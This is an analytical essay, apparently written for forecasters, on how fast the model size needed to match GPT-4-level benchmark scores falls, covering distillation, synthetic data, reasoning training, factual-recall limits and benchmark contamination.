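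Different measures of size can give very different rates, as two Qwen models show. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in April 2025, outperforms Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier. The older model has 2.4 times as many total parameters and 24 times as many active ones, and it took about ten times as much compute to train. The halving time is therefore about 6 months by total parameters and under 2 months by active parameters. The newer model still costs more to use, because it writes far more tokens per answer at a similar price per token.

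#### Sixfold or sixtyfold?

Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year, or by half every 4.6 months. They assumed that a model's capability is the sum of two terms, one proportional to the logarithm of its training compute and one for the quality of its software. They estimated the effect of compute from only a dozen of Meta's Llama models, which leaves a lot of uncertainty, and attributed the remaining improvement to software. They also tracked which model used the least training compute to reach each capability level. This gave estimates ranging from a twofold to a 400-fold fall per year, with a median of about tenfold, but they considered the method less reliable.

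One analyst preferred the second method and applied it to more models from 2023 to 2025, using scores on the Artificial Analysis index. For each score level, the analyst drew a line through the models that had set a new record for the least training compute. Based on a weighted average of the slopes, the training compute needed for a given score fell about 60-fold per year, halving every 2 months. Based on the median slope, it fell 16-fold per year, halving every 3 months.

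One critic replied that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, two models that used enormous amounts of compute for their ability. When the analyst recalculated without them, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic conceded the point. But the critic noted that the analyst's estimates, across score levels and choices of data, ranged from 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold per year, which suggests the method is fragile. Later models are also more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks, and they often reason at length, which shifts some of the compute from training to answering.

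The analyst and the critic disagreed less than the headline figure suggests. After taking other evidence into account, the analyst estimated a 20-fold fall overall, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. The critic's forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold fall. An estimate of 10-fold to 20-fold is therefore easier to defend than 60-fold, but it describes the fall in the training resources needed to catch up, not how small the resulting model will be.

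Size can fall faster than compute if developers keep increasing the amount of training data. An elevenfold yearly fall in size would be consistent with a sixfold yearly fall in compute if developers trained small models on about 80% more tokens each year. Developers have made much larger increases than that. Meta trained the first LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3, just over a year later, on 15 trillion.

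#### Prices

According to the Tsinghua team, the price per token for performance at GPT-3.5's level fell 266-fold between December 2022 and August 2024, halving about every two and a half months. Prices fell faster than model size partly because the software for running models improved.

Price per token can mislead when models use very different numbers of tokens, so *The Price of Progress* multiplies it by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. The paper estimates that the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold per year among models that offered the best combination of score and price, but only about half as fast across all models. The fall was about threefold per year when the paper counted only open-weight models, to reduce the effect of profit margins, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

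The rate also varies with the score. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold per year for models in the highest score band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. If required sizes behave similarly, much smaller models might match a new frontier score quite quickly, and each later halving in size might take longer. This is tentative, because competition affects prices most when a capability is new.

Here are the main estimates on a common scale:

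| What falls | Basis of the estimate | Fall per year | Halving time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Densing law, journal version | 11-fold | 3.5 |
| Parameters | Leaderboard of open models | 10-fold | 3.6 |
| Parameters | 60% on MMLU, from PaLM | 12-fold | 3.4 |
| Parameters | 60% on MMLU, from Chinchilla | 4-fold | 6.0 |
| Training compute | Statistical model based on the ECI | 6-fold | 4.6 |
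| Training compute | Record-setting models, median | 16-fold | 3.0 |
| Price | Cost of running a benchmark | 5- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 5.2 |
| Price | The same, open-weight models, without hardware gains | 3-fold | 7.6 |

Most of these halving times are similar, but they shouldn't be treated as measurements of one underlying rate, because the measures can differ by a factor of ten for a single pair of models, as they do for Qwen. A forecast with a parameter limit should use a rate for parameters, or for total parameters if that is what is limited.

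### How far can a forecaster trust the trend?

The densing law follows the densest model available at each date, so it suits a question about the first small model to reach a score, but not one about a typical small model. It also somewhat overstates progress, because benchmark scores involve luck, and the luckiest of 50 models will look better than the luckiest of 5 even if nobody has made any progress. If luck typically changes a model's measured density by a factor of 1.5, going from 5 models to 50 would raise the expected record by a factor of about 1.6, or two thirds of a doubling. The published trend covers more than seven doublings, so luck on this scale would turn a true doubling time of 3.8 months into a measured one of 3.5.

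Saturated benchmarks can cause larger errors. Near the top of the S-shaped curve, a tiny difference in score means a large difference in loss, and so in effective size. On a test with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, a one-point error distorts the estimated loss about five times as much at a score of 95% as at 50%. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) describes MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval as saturated. The Tsinghua team acknowledged that researchers will have to keep replacing the benchmarks, and that contaminated training data may have inflated some densities.

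The law also covers only base models. The Tsinghua team argued that further training would mix the quality of the underlying model with the quality of human feedback. The team also left out long reasoning. In a strict comparison of base models on MMLU, the formula's date of May 2025 for a 10-billion-parameter model to match GPT-4 looks too early, since even the base version of Qwen3 8B fell short of GPT-4.

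The formula's success with GPT-4 may be partly due to errors that cancelled out. GPT-4's total parameter count probably overstates the size of the dense model that would have been needed in 2023, which makes the predicted date too late. But further training and reasoning, which the law doesn't include, improved the small models and brought the real date forward. Forecasters can't count on the same cancellation for GPT-5. The Tsinghua team suggested that future versions compare the computation models use to answer, rather than their parameters, because reasoning has become so important.

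Using the law for GPT-4 also means extrapolating well beyond its data, because the curve that links loss to score is based on models with at most tens of billions of parameters, and GPT-4 is reportedly dozens of times larger. Nor can the required size keep halving indefinitely. If it halved every 3.5 months, a model with 1 billion parameters should have matched GPT-4 in May 2026, and one with 100 million should do so in April 2027. The available results for such small models are discouraging, with Qwen3.5-0.8B doing worse than guessing on GPQA.

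A single halving time also hides large differences between tests. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened. The questions are meant to be impossible to answer by reasoning. Li then used results from 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to fit a formula:

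$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10}(N) + \beta_2 \times \text{months}$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the gain in accuracy from a tenfold increase in model size, and $\beta_2$ is the monthly gain among models of the same size. A tenfold increase in size added about 15 percentage points, so a doubling added about 4.5. If the required size halved every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should have gained about 1.3 points a month. Li estimated a gain of 0.13 points a month, which he couldn't distinguish from zero. Taken at face value, that estimate implies a halving time of nearly three years. Even the top of Li's 95% interval, 0.33 points a month, implies a halving time of about 14 months.

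This is not a direct test of the densing law, because Li's formula describes the average model and the law describes the best one. But the averaging can't explain the lack of progress, because the same method finds rapid gains on other benchmarks. Small models improve faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. At a fixed size, scores rose by 2.0 points a month on GPQA Diamond, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and 0.6 on MMLU. On the factual test SimpleQA, they rose by 0.03 points a month, although only ten models had published scores.

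*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates that the best 13-billion-parameter models could score about 94% on the hardest MATH problems but only about 52% on MMLU-Pro. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model released the same month as the paper, scored 82.5% on MMLU-Pro, according to Alibaba. Much of the apparent limit at this size was therefore probably due to the models and test settings behind the estimate.

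Size still mattered for knowledge-heavy tests in late 2026. *JFinBench* (2026), which uses questions from recent Japanese financial certification exams, found a correlation of 0.82 between score and total parameters among nine open-weight models. But a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three models with around a trillion parameters, despite having about half as many.

A halving time of 3 to 4 months is reasonable for a threshold in science or mathematics, and a longer one is reasonable for a broad exam. If a question requires a small model to match GPT-4's recall of obscure facts, the formula could easily be wrong by years.

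## What lets small models catch up, and what limits them?

The model size needed for a given benchmark score can keep halving only while the methods behind the trend keep producing gains. Developers of small models have relied mainly on training on far more text, distilling stronger models, generating synthetic data, and teaching models to reason at length before answering. Some of the gains from these methods can't be repeated, and none of the methods has much improved small models' recall of obscure facts.

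### More text per parameter

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can use it to train a bigger model or to train on more text. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla put the best balance at about 20 tokens per parameter. But that ratio is based only on the cost of training. A company with many users also pays to run the model, so it can save money by "overtraining" a smaller one, which means training it on more than 20 tokens per parameter.

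Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-32B on 554 tokens per parameter, according to Epoch AI, nearly 28 times the Chinchilla ratio of 20. The training took about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations. At the Chinchilla ratio, the same compute would have trained a model with about 170 billion parameters. That model would probably have been somewhat better but would have cost about five times as much to run.

Epoch AI found that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Part of this growth comes from mixture-of-experts designs. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter.

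Developers can train small models on even more text, with diminishing returns. In the loss formula behind the densing law, more text shrinks the data term but not the size term. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 8,000 tokens per parameter instead of 400 would take only about 40% more compute than Alibaba used for Qwen2.5-32B, but more than four times as many tokens, 80 trillion in total. OpenAI may already have trained on that much. The computing time it reported for gpt-oss-120b would be enough for roughly 90 to 190 trillion tokens, if nearly all of it went to initial training.

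### Distillation

A small model can learn from a stronger "teacher" in two ways. The simpler one is to collect the teacher's written answers and train on them as ordinary text. The other uses the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a sampled answer supplies one word, Canberra. The full output might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6%, Melbourne 2% and everything else a tiny share, which also tells the student which mistakes are nearly right. The student then minimises

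$$\text{loss} = -\sum_a p_T(a)\,\log q_S(a)$$

where $p_T(a)$ and $q_S(a)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token a. Ordinary training uses the same formula, with $p_T$ equal to 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others.

Getting a teacher's full probabilities usually requires access to its weights, while anyone with an account can collect its answers. Alibaba used both to train its small Qwen3 models. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the students first trained on the teachers' answers. They then generated their own answers, and further training moved their probabilities towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B.

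*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled study of the second method, distillation, with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain amount of student training, which was greater for larger students. If a developer had to train a teacher for just one student, using all the compute on the student was better. For a company that already has a strong model, as every frontier developer does, distillation therefore takes less compute to reach a given quality, but it doesn't raise the limit on what a model of that size can learn.

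Running the teacher also takes compute. A model needs roughly 2 operations per parameter to process a token and 6 to learn from it. Training a 10-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Getting the probabilities for those tokens from a 100-billion-parameter teacher takes $2 \times 10^{23}$, over three times as much, although the developer can store the probabilities and reuse them for other students.

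A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues found that beyond some point a stronger teacher made the student worse, because its predictions became too hard for the student to imitate. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that in one test a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters produced a better student than one with 8 billion, and that even teachers weaker than the student could help. Both studies concern the initial stage of training and quite small models, so they provide less evidence about learning to reason from a frontier model's worked solutions.

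### Synthetic and filtered data

Phi-4, the first small model to pass the original GPT-4 on the ECI, trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Of these, 40% were synthetic text, 15% were web pages rewritten by models, 15% were filtered web text, 20% were code, and 10% came from books, academic papers and similar sources. Only about 290 billion of the synthetic tokens were distinct, so Phi-4 trained on each of them nearly 14 times.

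Abdin and colleagues at Microsoft started from human-written passages and had language models turn them into exercises, discussions and step-by-step solutions. They argue that models learn more easily from such text. A model has to work through the steps of a mathematics problem before it can produce the answer, and synthetic solutions follow that order, while human solutions may begin with the answer.

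Phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, by 5.5 points on GPQA and 5.8 on MATH. Filtering helps explain how, because it let Phi-4 learn from data that was better than GPT-4o's typical output. The team generated several answers to each question, kept the most common one, and dropped questions on which the answers all agreed or all differed. If a teacher solves a problem 60% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts is right 68% of the time. For code, the team ran and tested the programs.

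But this recipe made factual recall worse. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone. It scored 12.1 points higher than Phi-3 Medium on HumanEval and 4.9 points higher on MATH, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When rewritten web pages made up half the data, the TriviaQA gap shrank to 7.7 points. Phi-4 scored 3.0% on SimpleQA, compared with 7.6% for Phi-3 Medium, which is the same size. Some of that drop may come from training Phi-4 to decline to answer instead of guessing.

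### Reasoning before answering

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a large model to reason. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each one a reward r for a correct result in the right format, then compared it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training made answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, A is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. During training, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer.

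If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question. This is probably one reason the method works less well on small models, which fail more often. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), small models distilled from R1 did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. Distillation gives the small model complete solutions to problems it could never have solved by trial and error.

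Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the scores of R1 and of four Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on its answers:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 total, 37 active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
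| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Alibaba's own version of Qwen2.5-14B, as tested by Abdin and colleagues, scored 18 points lower on MATH and 16 points lower on GPQA than the distilled version, which has no extra parameters. The test settings differ, but such differences usually produce much smaller gaps.

DeepSeek released these models in January 2025, and the two smallest both beat the 31% that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored on GPQA Diamond. That shortens the lag on this test to at most 19 months, both for models under 10 billion parameters and for those under 5 billion. The evidence for the 1.5-billion-parameter model is weaker because it leads by only about six questions.

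How much a small model loses depends on the test. From 32 billion to 7 billion parameters, scores fall by 1.5 points on MATH, 13 on GPQA Diamond and 17 on AIME. Epoch AI judged that distillation can reduce compute several-fold for a broad range of abilities, and by much more for a narrow one. It would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

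Long reasoning also makes a model more expensive to run. On one set of mathematics contests, the reasoning model QwQ used four times as many tokens as Phi-4 and had more than twice as many parameters, which made it roughly ten times as expensive to run. Reasoning does not recover facts that a model never stored. Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning on questions about obscure facts. Reasoning added 2.3 points on average and nothing on the most obscure questions.

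### Which gains can be repeated?

Frontier models shrank after GPT-4 for some of the same reasons. In December 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o about twice as fast as GPT-4 Turbo and at a third of the price, from which Erdil inferred that GPT-4o was much smaller than GPT-4. He attributed the shift to smaller models to a surge in demand, a correction to the scaling laws, test-time compute and synthetic data.

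Chinchilla's correction to the ratio of training text to model size was a one-time gain. Before Chinchilla, developers followed a 2020 scaling law that favoured very large models trained on little text. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters released in July 2022, was trained on only about 2 tokens per parameter. Moving to 20 tokens per parameter made models smaller and better for the same compute. Halving times measured from the oversized models of 2022 include this gain, so future halvings will probably take longer.

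Erdil also expected the surge in demand after ChatGPT to be largely a one-time effect. The surge had pushed companies towards overtraining and distillation because they suddenly had far more users to serve. Demand can keep growing without causing another shift of that size.

In late 2024, small models could still gain from test-time compute and synthetic data because not every laboratory had fully adopted these methods. By 2026, most of the leading small models reasoned before answering. Better reasoning training can still improve them, but they have already made the one-time gain from adding reasoning. Gains from synthetic data look more repeatable, since each stronger generation of models can write and check better training material. Distillation can also produce new gains whenever a better teacher model becomes available.

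Other factors favor larger models. As chips improve, larger models become affordable to run. Erdil also expected larger models to make better use of a big reasoning budget, because a small one may fail to follow a long argument or miss a complicated pattern. If so, it will be harder for small models to match a frontier model that reasons for a very long time than one that answers quickly.

### What if teachers become unavailable?

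Two of the more repeatable methods, distillation and synthetic data, depend on access to stronger models. That access became a political issue in 2026. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on outputs from its Claude models. The Next Web reported that in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In November, a US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

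Distillation can require little text. Epoch AI noted that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. At GPT-4o's late-2024 price of $10 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $40,000. Price is therefore no obstacle, and a company that wants to prevent distillation has to identify the customers doing it. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that enforcement will make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive but won't end it.

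Distillation can leave traces in a model's mistakes. Li compared the wrong answers that different models gave about obscure facts. Models from different companies rarely made the same mistake, and the median overlap was zero. But ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, shared 36% to 50% of its mistakes with GPT-4o, two other Western models and one of Alibaba's, which would be consistent with training on text from several of them. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 gave the same wrong answer as a version of GPT-5 on about 7 of 22 questions. This suggests distillation, but Li didn't consider it enough to rule out an innocent explanation.

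Cutting off access to American models' outputs would probably affect small Chinese models indirectly. Alibaba and DeepSeek distilled their small models from their own larger ones, which anyone can still download. If the larger models improved more slowly without American outputs to learn from, the small ones would too. If the lag of large open-weight models grew by three months, the lag of small ones might then grow by as much as three months.

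However, the first small model to match a frontier model could come from a company that still has access to such models. Microsoft made Phi-4 with the help of GPT-4o, and Google has distilled small Gemma models from larger ones. A frontier developer can always distil its own models, so much depends on whether these companies keep releasing small models and stating their sizes. New restrictions would also come too late to protect GPT-5, whose answers have been on sale since August 2025. They would matter more for future models, especially if companies keep the strongest ones to themselves or sell them only to chosen customers, as Epoch AI suggests they might.

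### How many facts fit in a parameter?

A model without search has to store every obscure fact it needs in its parameters, and researchers have tried to measure how much those parameters can hold.

Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people. Each had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and a workplace determined by the employer. Because the choices were random, the researchers knew how much information the data contained. A choice among 200 birth cities takes $\log_2 200$, or 7.6 bits, and a whole biography takes about 48 bits, not counting the name. They trained models from scratch on the biographies and tested what the models had learned. They used each model's accuracy to calculate the fewest bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of parameters.

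Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, but storing it in 4 bits, as home users often do, cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Mixtures of experts lost little capacity even though they used under a tenth of their parameters at a time, so total parameters are a better guide than active parameters to how much a model can know.

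In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used sequences of random tokens instead. These have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The team measured how many bits each trained model saved when compressing its training data, and increased the amount of data until the total saving levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's partly because it counts anything that makes the training data easier to predict, whereas theirs counts facts.

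The models in the Morris capacity tests had fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying the result to 10 billion is a big extrapolation. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels that gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The number evidently depends on the set-up. Here is what each estimate implies for a model with 10 billion parameters:

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 10 billion parameters |
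|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2.5 gigabytes |
| Invented facts, each seen 100 times | 1 | 1.25 gigabytes |
| Invented facts, after compression to 4 bits | 0.7 | 0.9 gigabytes |
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 4.5 gigabytes |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 1.0 gigabyte |

At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-4 could store 450 gigabytes of knowledge if the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters is right, while a 10-billion-parameter model could store 2.5 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 gigabytes, so the smaller model could still, in principle, hold all of it.

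In practice, small models fall far short of the storage limit because real training data repeats most facts too rarely and mixes them with text of little value. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, the capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold when each fact appeared 100 times. Adding a source label to the start of the useful text reduced the loss to twofold. Better training could therefore help small models remember more, up to the storage limit.

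### Factual recall in real models

Small models have so far shown little sign of catching up on factual questions. On SimpleQA in late 2024, GPT-4o mini scored 9.9%, about a quarter of GPT-4o's score. Li's 2026 test found almost no progress among models of the same size. GPT-4 answered 68.6% of that test's questions correctly, and on Li's fitted line a typical open-weight model needs roughly 620 billion parameters to match it, with a 90% range from about 200 billion to 2 trillion. The same line gives 50% for a model with 40 billion parameters and 40% for one with 10 billion.

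A 10-billion-parameter model would therefore have to gain about 28 points. That would take about seven years even at 0.33 points a month, the top of Li's range for progress at a fixed model size.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the way Li built the test favours large models. He sorted the questions using a series of models of increasing size and dropped any that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong, which strengthens the link between size and score. Newer models may also decline to answer more often, and the scoring treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which could hide some progress. But SimpleQA didn't use this filter, and the few models with SimpleQA scores show the same lack of progress.

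Some facts are harder for models to recall than others. For well-known places and institutions, models could supply the name 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%, probably because texts that mention a famous bridge seldom give its opening date. A small model can therefore seem knowledgeable about familiar topics and still lack the details.

### Can search replace stored facts?

A model that can look things up needs to remember less. *Beyond Scaling* (Tian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that for a personal assistant, which mostly handles files, calendars and summaries, good control of tools now matters more than knowledge stored in the model. It reports that the 4-billion-parameter WideSeek-R1-4B performs about as well as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on benchmarks of tool use and finding information. A phone can also store English Wikipedia for a model to search. Its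 roughly 4.5 billion words take up about 27 gigabytes as plain text, at six bytes a word.

This argument works well for tasks where each missing fact is easy to name and look up. But the comparison with DeepSeek-R1 doesn't show how much search would narrow the gap on SimpleQA, and frontier models can use search too. Matching GPT-4 when only the small model can search is a different threshold from matching it when both can.

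The model also has to search when it needs to, which it may not do if it is confident in a false answer. On Li's questions about founding years, 37% to 47% of the answers were wrong, often because models gave a plausible year instead of indicating that they lacked the answer.

A model needs some knowledge to decide what to look up. It can search for the symptoms of a rare disease only after it has thought of that disease, and a small model may never think of it. Background knowledge also helps a model recognise a search result that is out of date or wrong. Tian and colleagues concede that small models still lag well behind on tasks that need deep world knowledge, and that a 4-billion-parameter model lacks the broad knowledge that often protects large models from mistakes. They propose compensating with software that detects and corrects errors, but it is still unclear whether such software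 can replace knowledge the model never had.

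## How much does a benchmark match tell us?

In November 2023, eight months after GPT-4's release, *Catch me if you can!* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that a model with 13 billion parameters had matched GPT-4 on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K after being trained on reworded copies of the test questions. The researchers belonged to LMSYS, the academic group that ran the voting site now called LMArena. They checked for contamination with OpenAI's own method, and it did not detect the reworded questions.

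### How rewording hides a test question

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a strong model such as GPT-4 reword each test question without changing its meaning. For example, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". If a program that looks for shared strings of words still matched the new wording to the original, the strong model tried again. The team then trained Meta's Llama 2 on the reworded questions, going through the MMLU set 16 times. For HumanEval, they used CodeLlama, Meta's programming version of Llama 2.

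| Test | 13B model before | 13B model after | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions and answer choices reworded | 54.8% | 85.9% | 86.4% |
| MMLU, only the questions reworded | 54.8% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% | 92.0% |

Translation worked too. After training on Chinese versions of the MMLU questions and choices, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 80.9%.

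The usual checks missed all this because they look for exact copies. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for 50-character strings that also appeared in test questions, and GPT-3's for shared runs of 13 words. When Yang and colleagues tried a ten-word version on reworded MMLU questions, it caught none of them. A slower method caught roughly nine in ten with no false alarms by finding the training texts closest in meaning to each test question and asking GPT-4 whether any of them was the same question reworded.

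The team also used this method to look for accidental contamination in public training data. A small sample of The Stack, a large collection of code, contained rewordings of 31 of HumanEval's 164 problems. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained rewordings of 21, so a developer can contaminate a model just by training it on synthetic data. Each of the two datasets that the team checked against MMLU contained rewordings of a much smaller share, about 75 of 14,042 test questions.

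Those counts can be used to estimate roughly how much accidental contamination could raise a score. Seventy-five questions can add at most half a point to an MMLU score. But a model that would otherwise fail half of the 31 HumanEval problems would gain more than nine points if training let it solve them all. Complete datasets probably contain more test questions than these samples did. Even so, accidental contamination is unlikely to add 31 points to an MMLU score, which is how much the LMSYS model gained from deliberate contamination.

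### A market without a contamination rule

The LMSYS result soon came up on a live Manifold question, *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?*, which used GPT-4's 86.4% as its threshold. One trader linked to the announcement, commented that "technically this has already been done", and asked whether evidence of contamination would rule a model out. The question's wording didn't cover contamination. On a literal reading, the 89.9% result would have qualified but the 85.9% one would not.

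The question's author wanted to know about malicious use, and so counted any model whose weights outsiders could get, even by theft. Memorising an exam doesn't make a model more useful to a criminal, so a model that met the threshold that way would have been no evidence about the risk.

A rule excluding every model with "evidence of contamination" would be too strict. Yang and colleagues note that OpenAI found a quarter of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data, so the rule would exclude GPT-4. It would be easier to exclude only models whose developers say they trained on the test questions or on rewordings of them.

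Another option is to drop the suspect test. Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* originally compared average scores on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Llama 3.1 405B had no reported HellaSwag score because of possible contamination, so the market's creator left that test out and resolved the question YES based on MMLU (88.6%) and ARC (96.9%). This was sensible, but traders had bet on an average of all three tests.

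### Writing new questions

Outsiders can rarely search a developer's training data, but they can write new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people about $180,000 to write and check problems in the same style, without help from language models. The team kept the resulting 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, private.

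A lower score on GSM1k would mean little if its problems were harder than GSM8K's. The researchers therefore matched the two sets on the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. They also showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, and asked them to find the odd one out. People succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In timed sessions, people solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems.

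The table shows how many percentage points lower each family of models scored, on average, on the new questions than on GSM8K. A negative number means the models did better on the new questions. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a second prompt, which used different worked examples.

| Family | Models tested | Average drop, main prompt | Average drop, second prompt | Largest drop, main prompt |
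|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 (Yi-6B) |
| Phi | 6 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 6.3 (Phi-2) |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 6.2 (8B) |
| Mistral | 10 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 3.5 (Mistral Medium) |
| Gemma | 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 4.3 (7B) |
| GPT | 4 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.9 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| Claude | 4 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.9 (Claude 3 Haiku) |

GPT-4 scored 91.1% on GSM8K and 92.3% on the private set of new questions, even though OpenAI had trained it on part of GSM8K's training set. Phi-3 Medium, the small model that beat GPT-4 by one problem on HumanEval, scored 87.4% on GSM8K and 85.4% on the new questions, so its gap to GPT-4 grew from 3.7 points to 6.9.

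The drops are real but modest, and they vary with the prompt. Llama 3 8B lost 6.2 points with one prompt and 2.3 with the other. Even models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2 solved half of the new problems, almost as many as Llama 2 70B, which has about 25 times as many parameters.

Memorised questions explain only part of these drops. Zhang and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.36) between the size of a model's drop and how likely it was to reproduce GSM8K's text word for word. One 7-billion-parameter model had one of the largest drops but was not especially likely to reproduce the text. The Llemma models had seen a few GSM8K problems in training and showed almost no drop. A developer can also overfit to a benchmark by collecting training data that resembles it, or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it. Epoch AI's warning that developers are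 more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks applies to these practices too.

### Medical exams and model size

Contamination can raise a large model's score as well as a small one's, so it doesn't always favor the small model. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this on medical questions. They gave 3,076 questions from four public benchmarks to a smaller and a larger model from each of six companies, then repeated most of the questions without the answer choices. Finally, they showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question, which should be easier for a model that was trained on the question.

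The larger models scored 8.7 points higher on average. The gap fell to 7.2 points when the researchers replaced two large models of undisclosed size with open-weight ones. It was only 1.3 points on PubMedQA, which asks yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, but 13.4 points on MedBullets, a set of difficult clinical cases.

The average gap is a rough guide to the effect of size. DeepSeek's smaller model still has 284 billion parameters, and it did as well as the larger one. Excluding that pair raises the average gap to about 10.4 points. Meta's pair increases the average, because its smaller model trails by almost 19 points. That model is also nine months older than the larger one, so some of the gap must be due to age.

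Multiple-choice questions also made the small models look better than they were. When the researchers removed the answer choices from the three benchmarks where this was possible, the gap between small and large models from the same company grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, and it grew for all six companies. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. A small model that matches a large one at choosing among four diagnoses may still be worse at making a diagnosis without options.

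Memorisation seems to explain little of these scores. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and every model was more accurate on the questions it could reconstruct, by 7.4 points on average. But most correct answers, including about 85% of those from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, were to questions the model could not reconstruct. This evidence is imperfect because a model can memorise an answer without the question's wording, or guess the question from unusual answer choices.

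The study also allows a rough comparison with GPT-4, using scores that earlier researchers had published:

| Benchmark | GPT-4 (2023) | Qwen3.5-9B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US licensing exam | 86.1% | 91.9% |
| MedMCQA, Indian entrance exams | 73.7% | 74.1% |
| PubMedQA, research abstracts | 81.2% | 80.8% |

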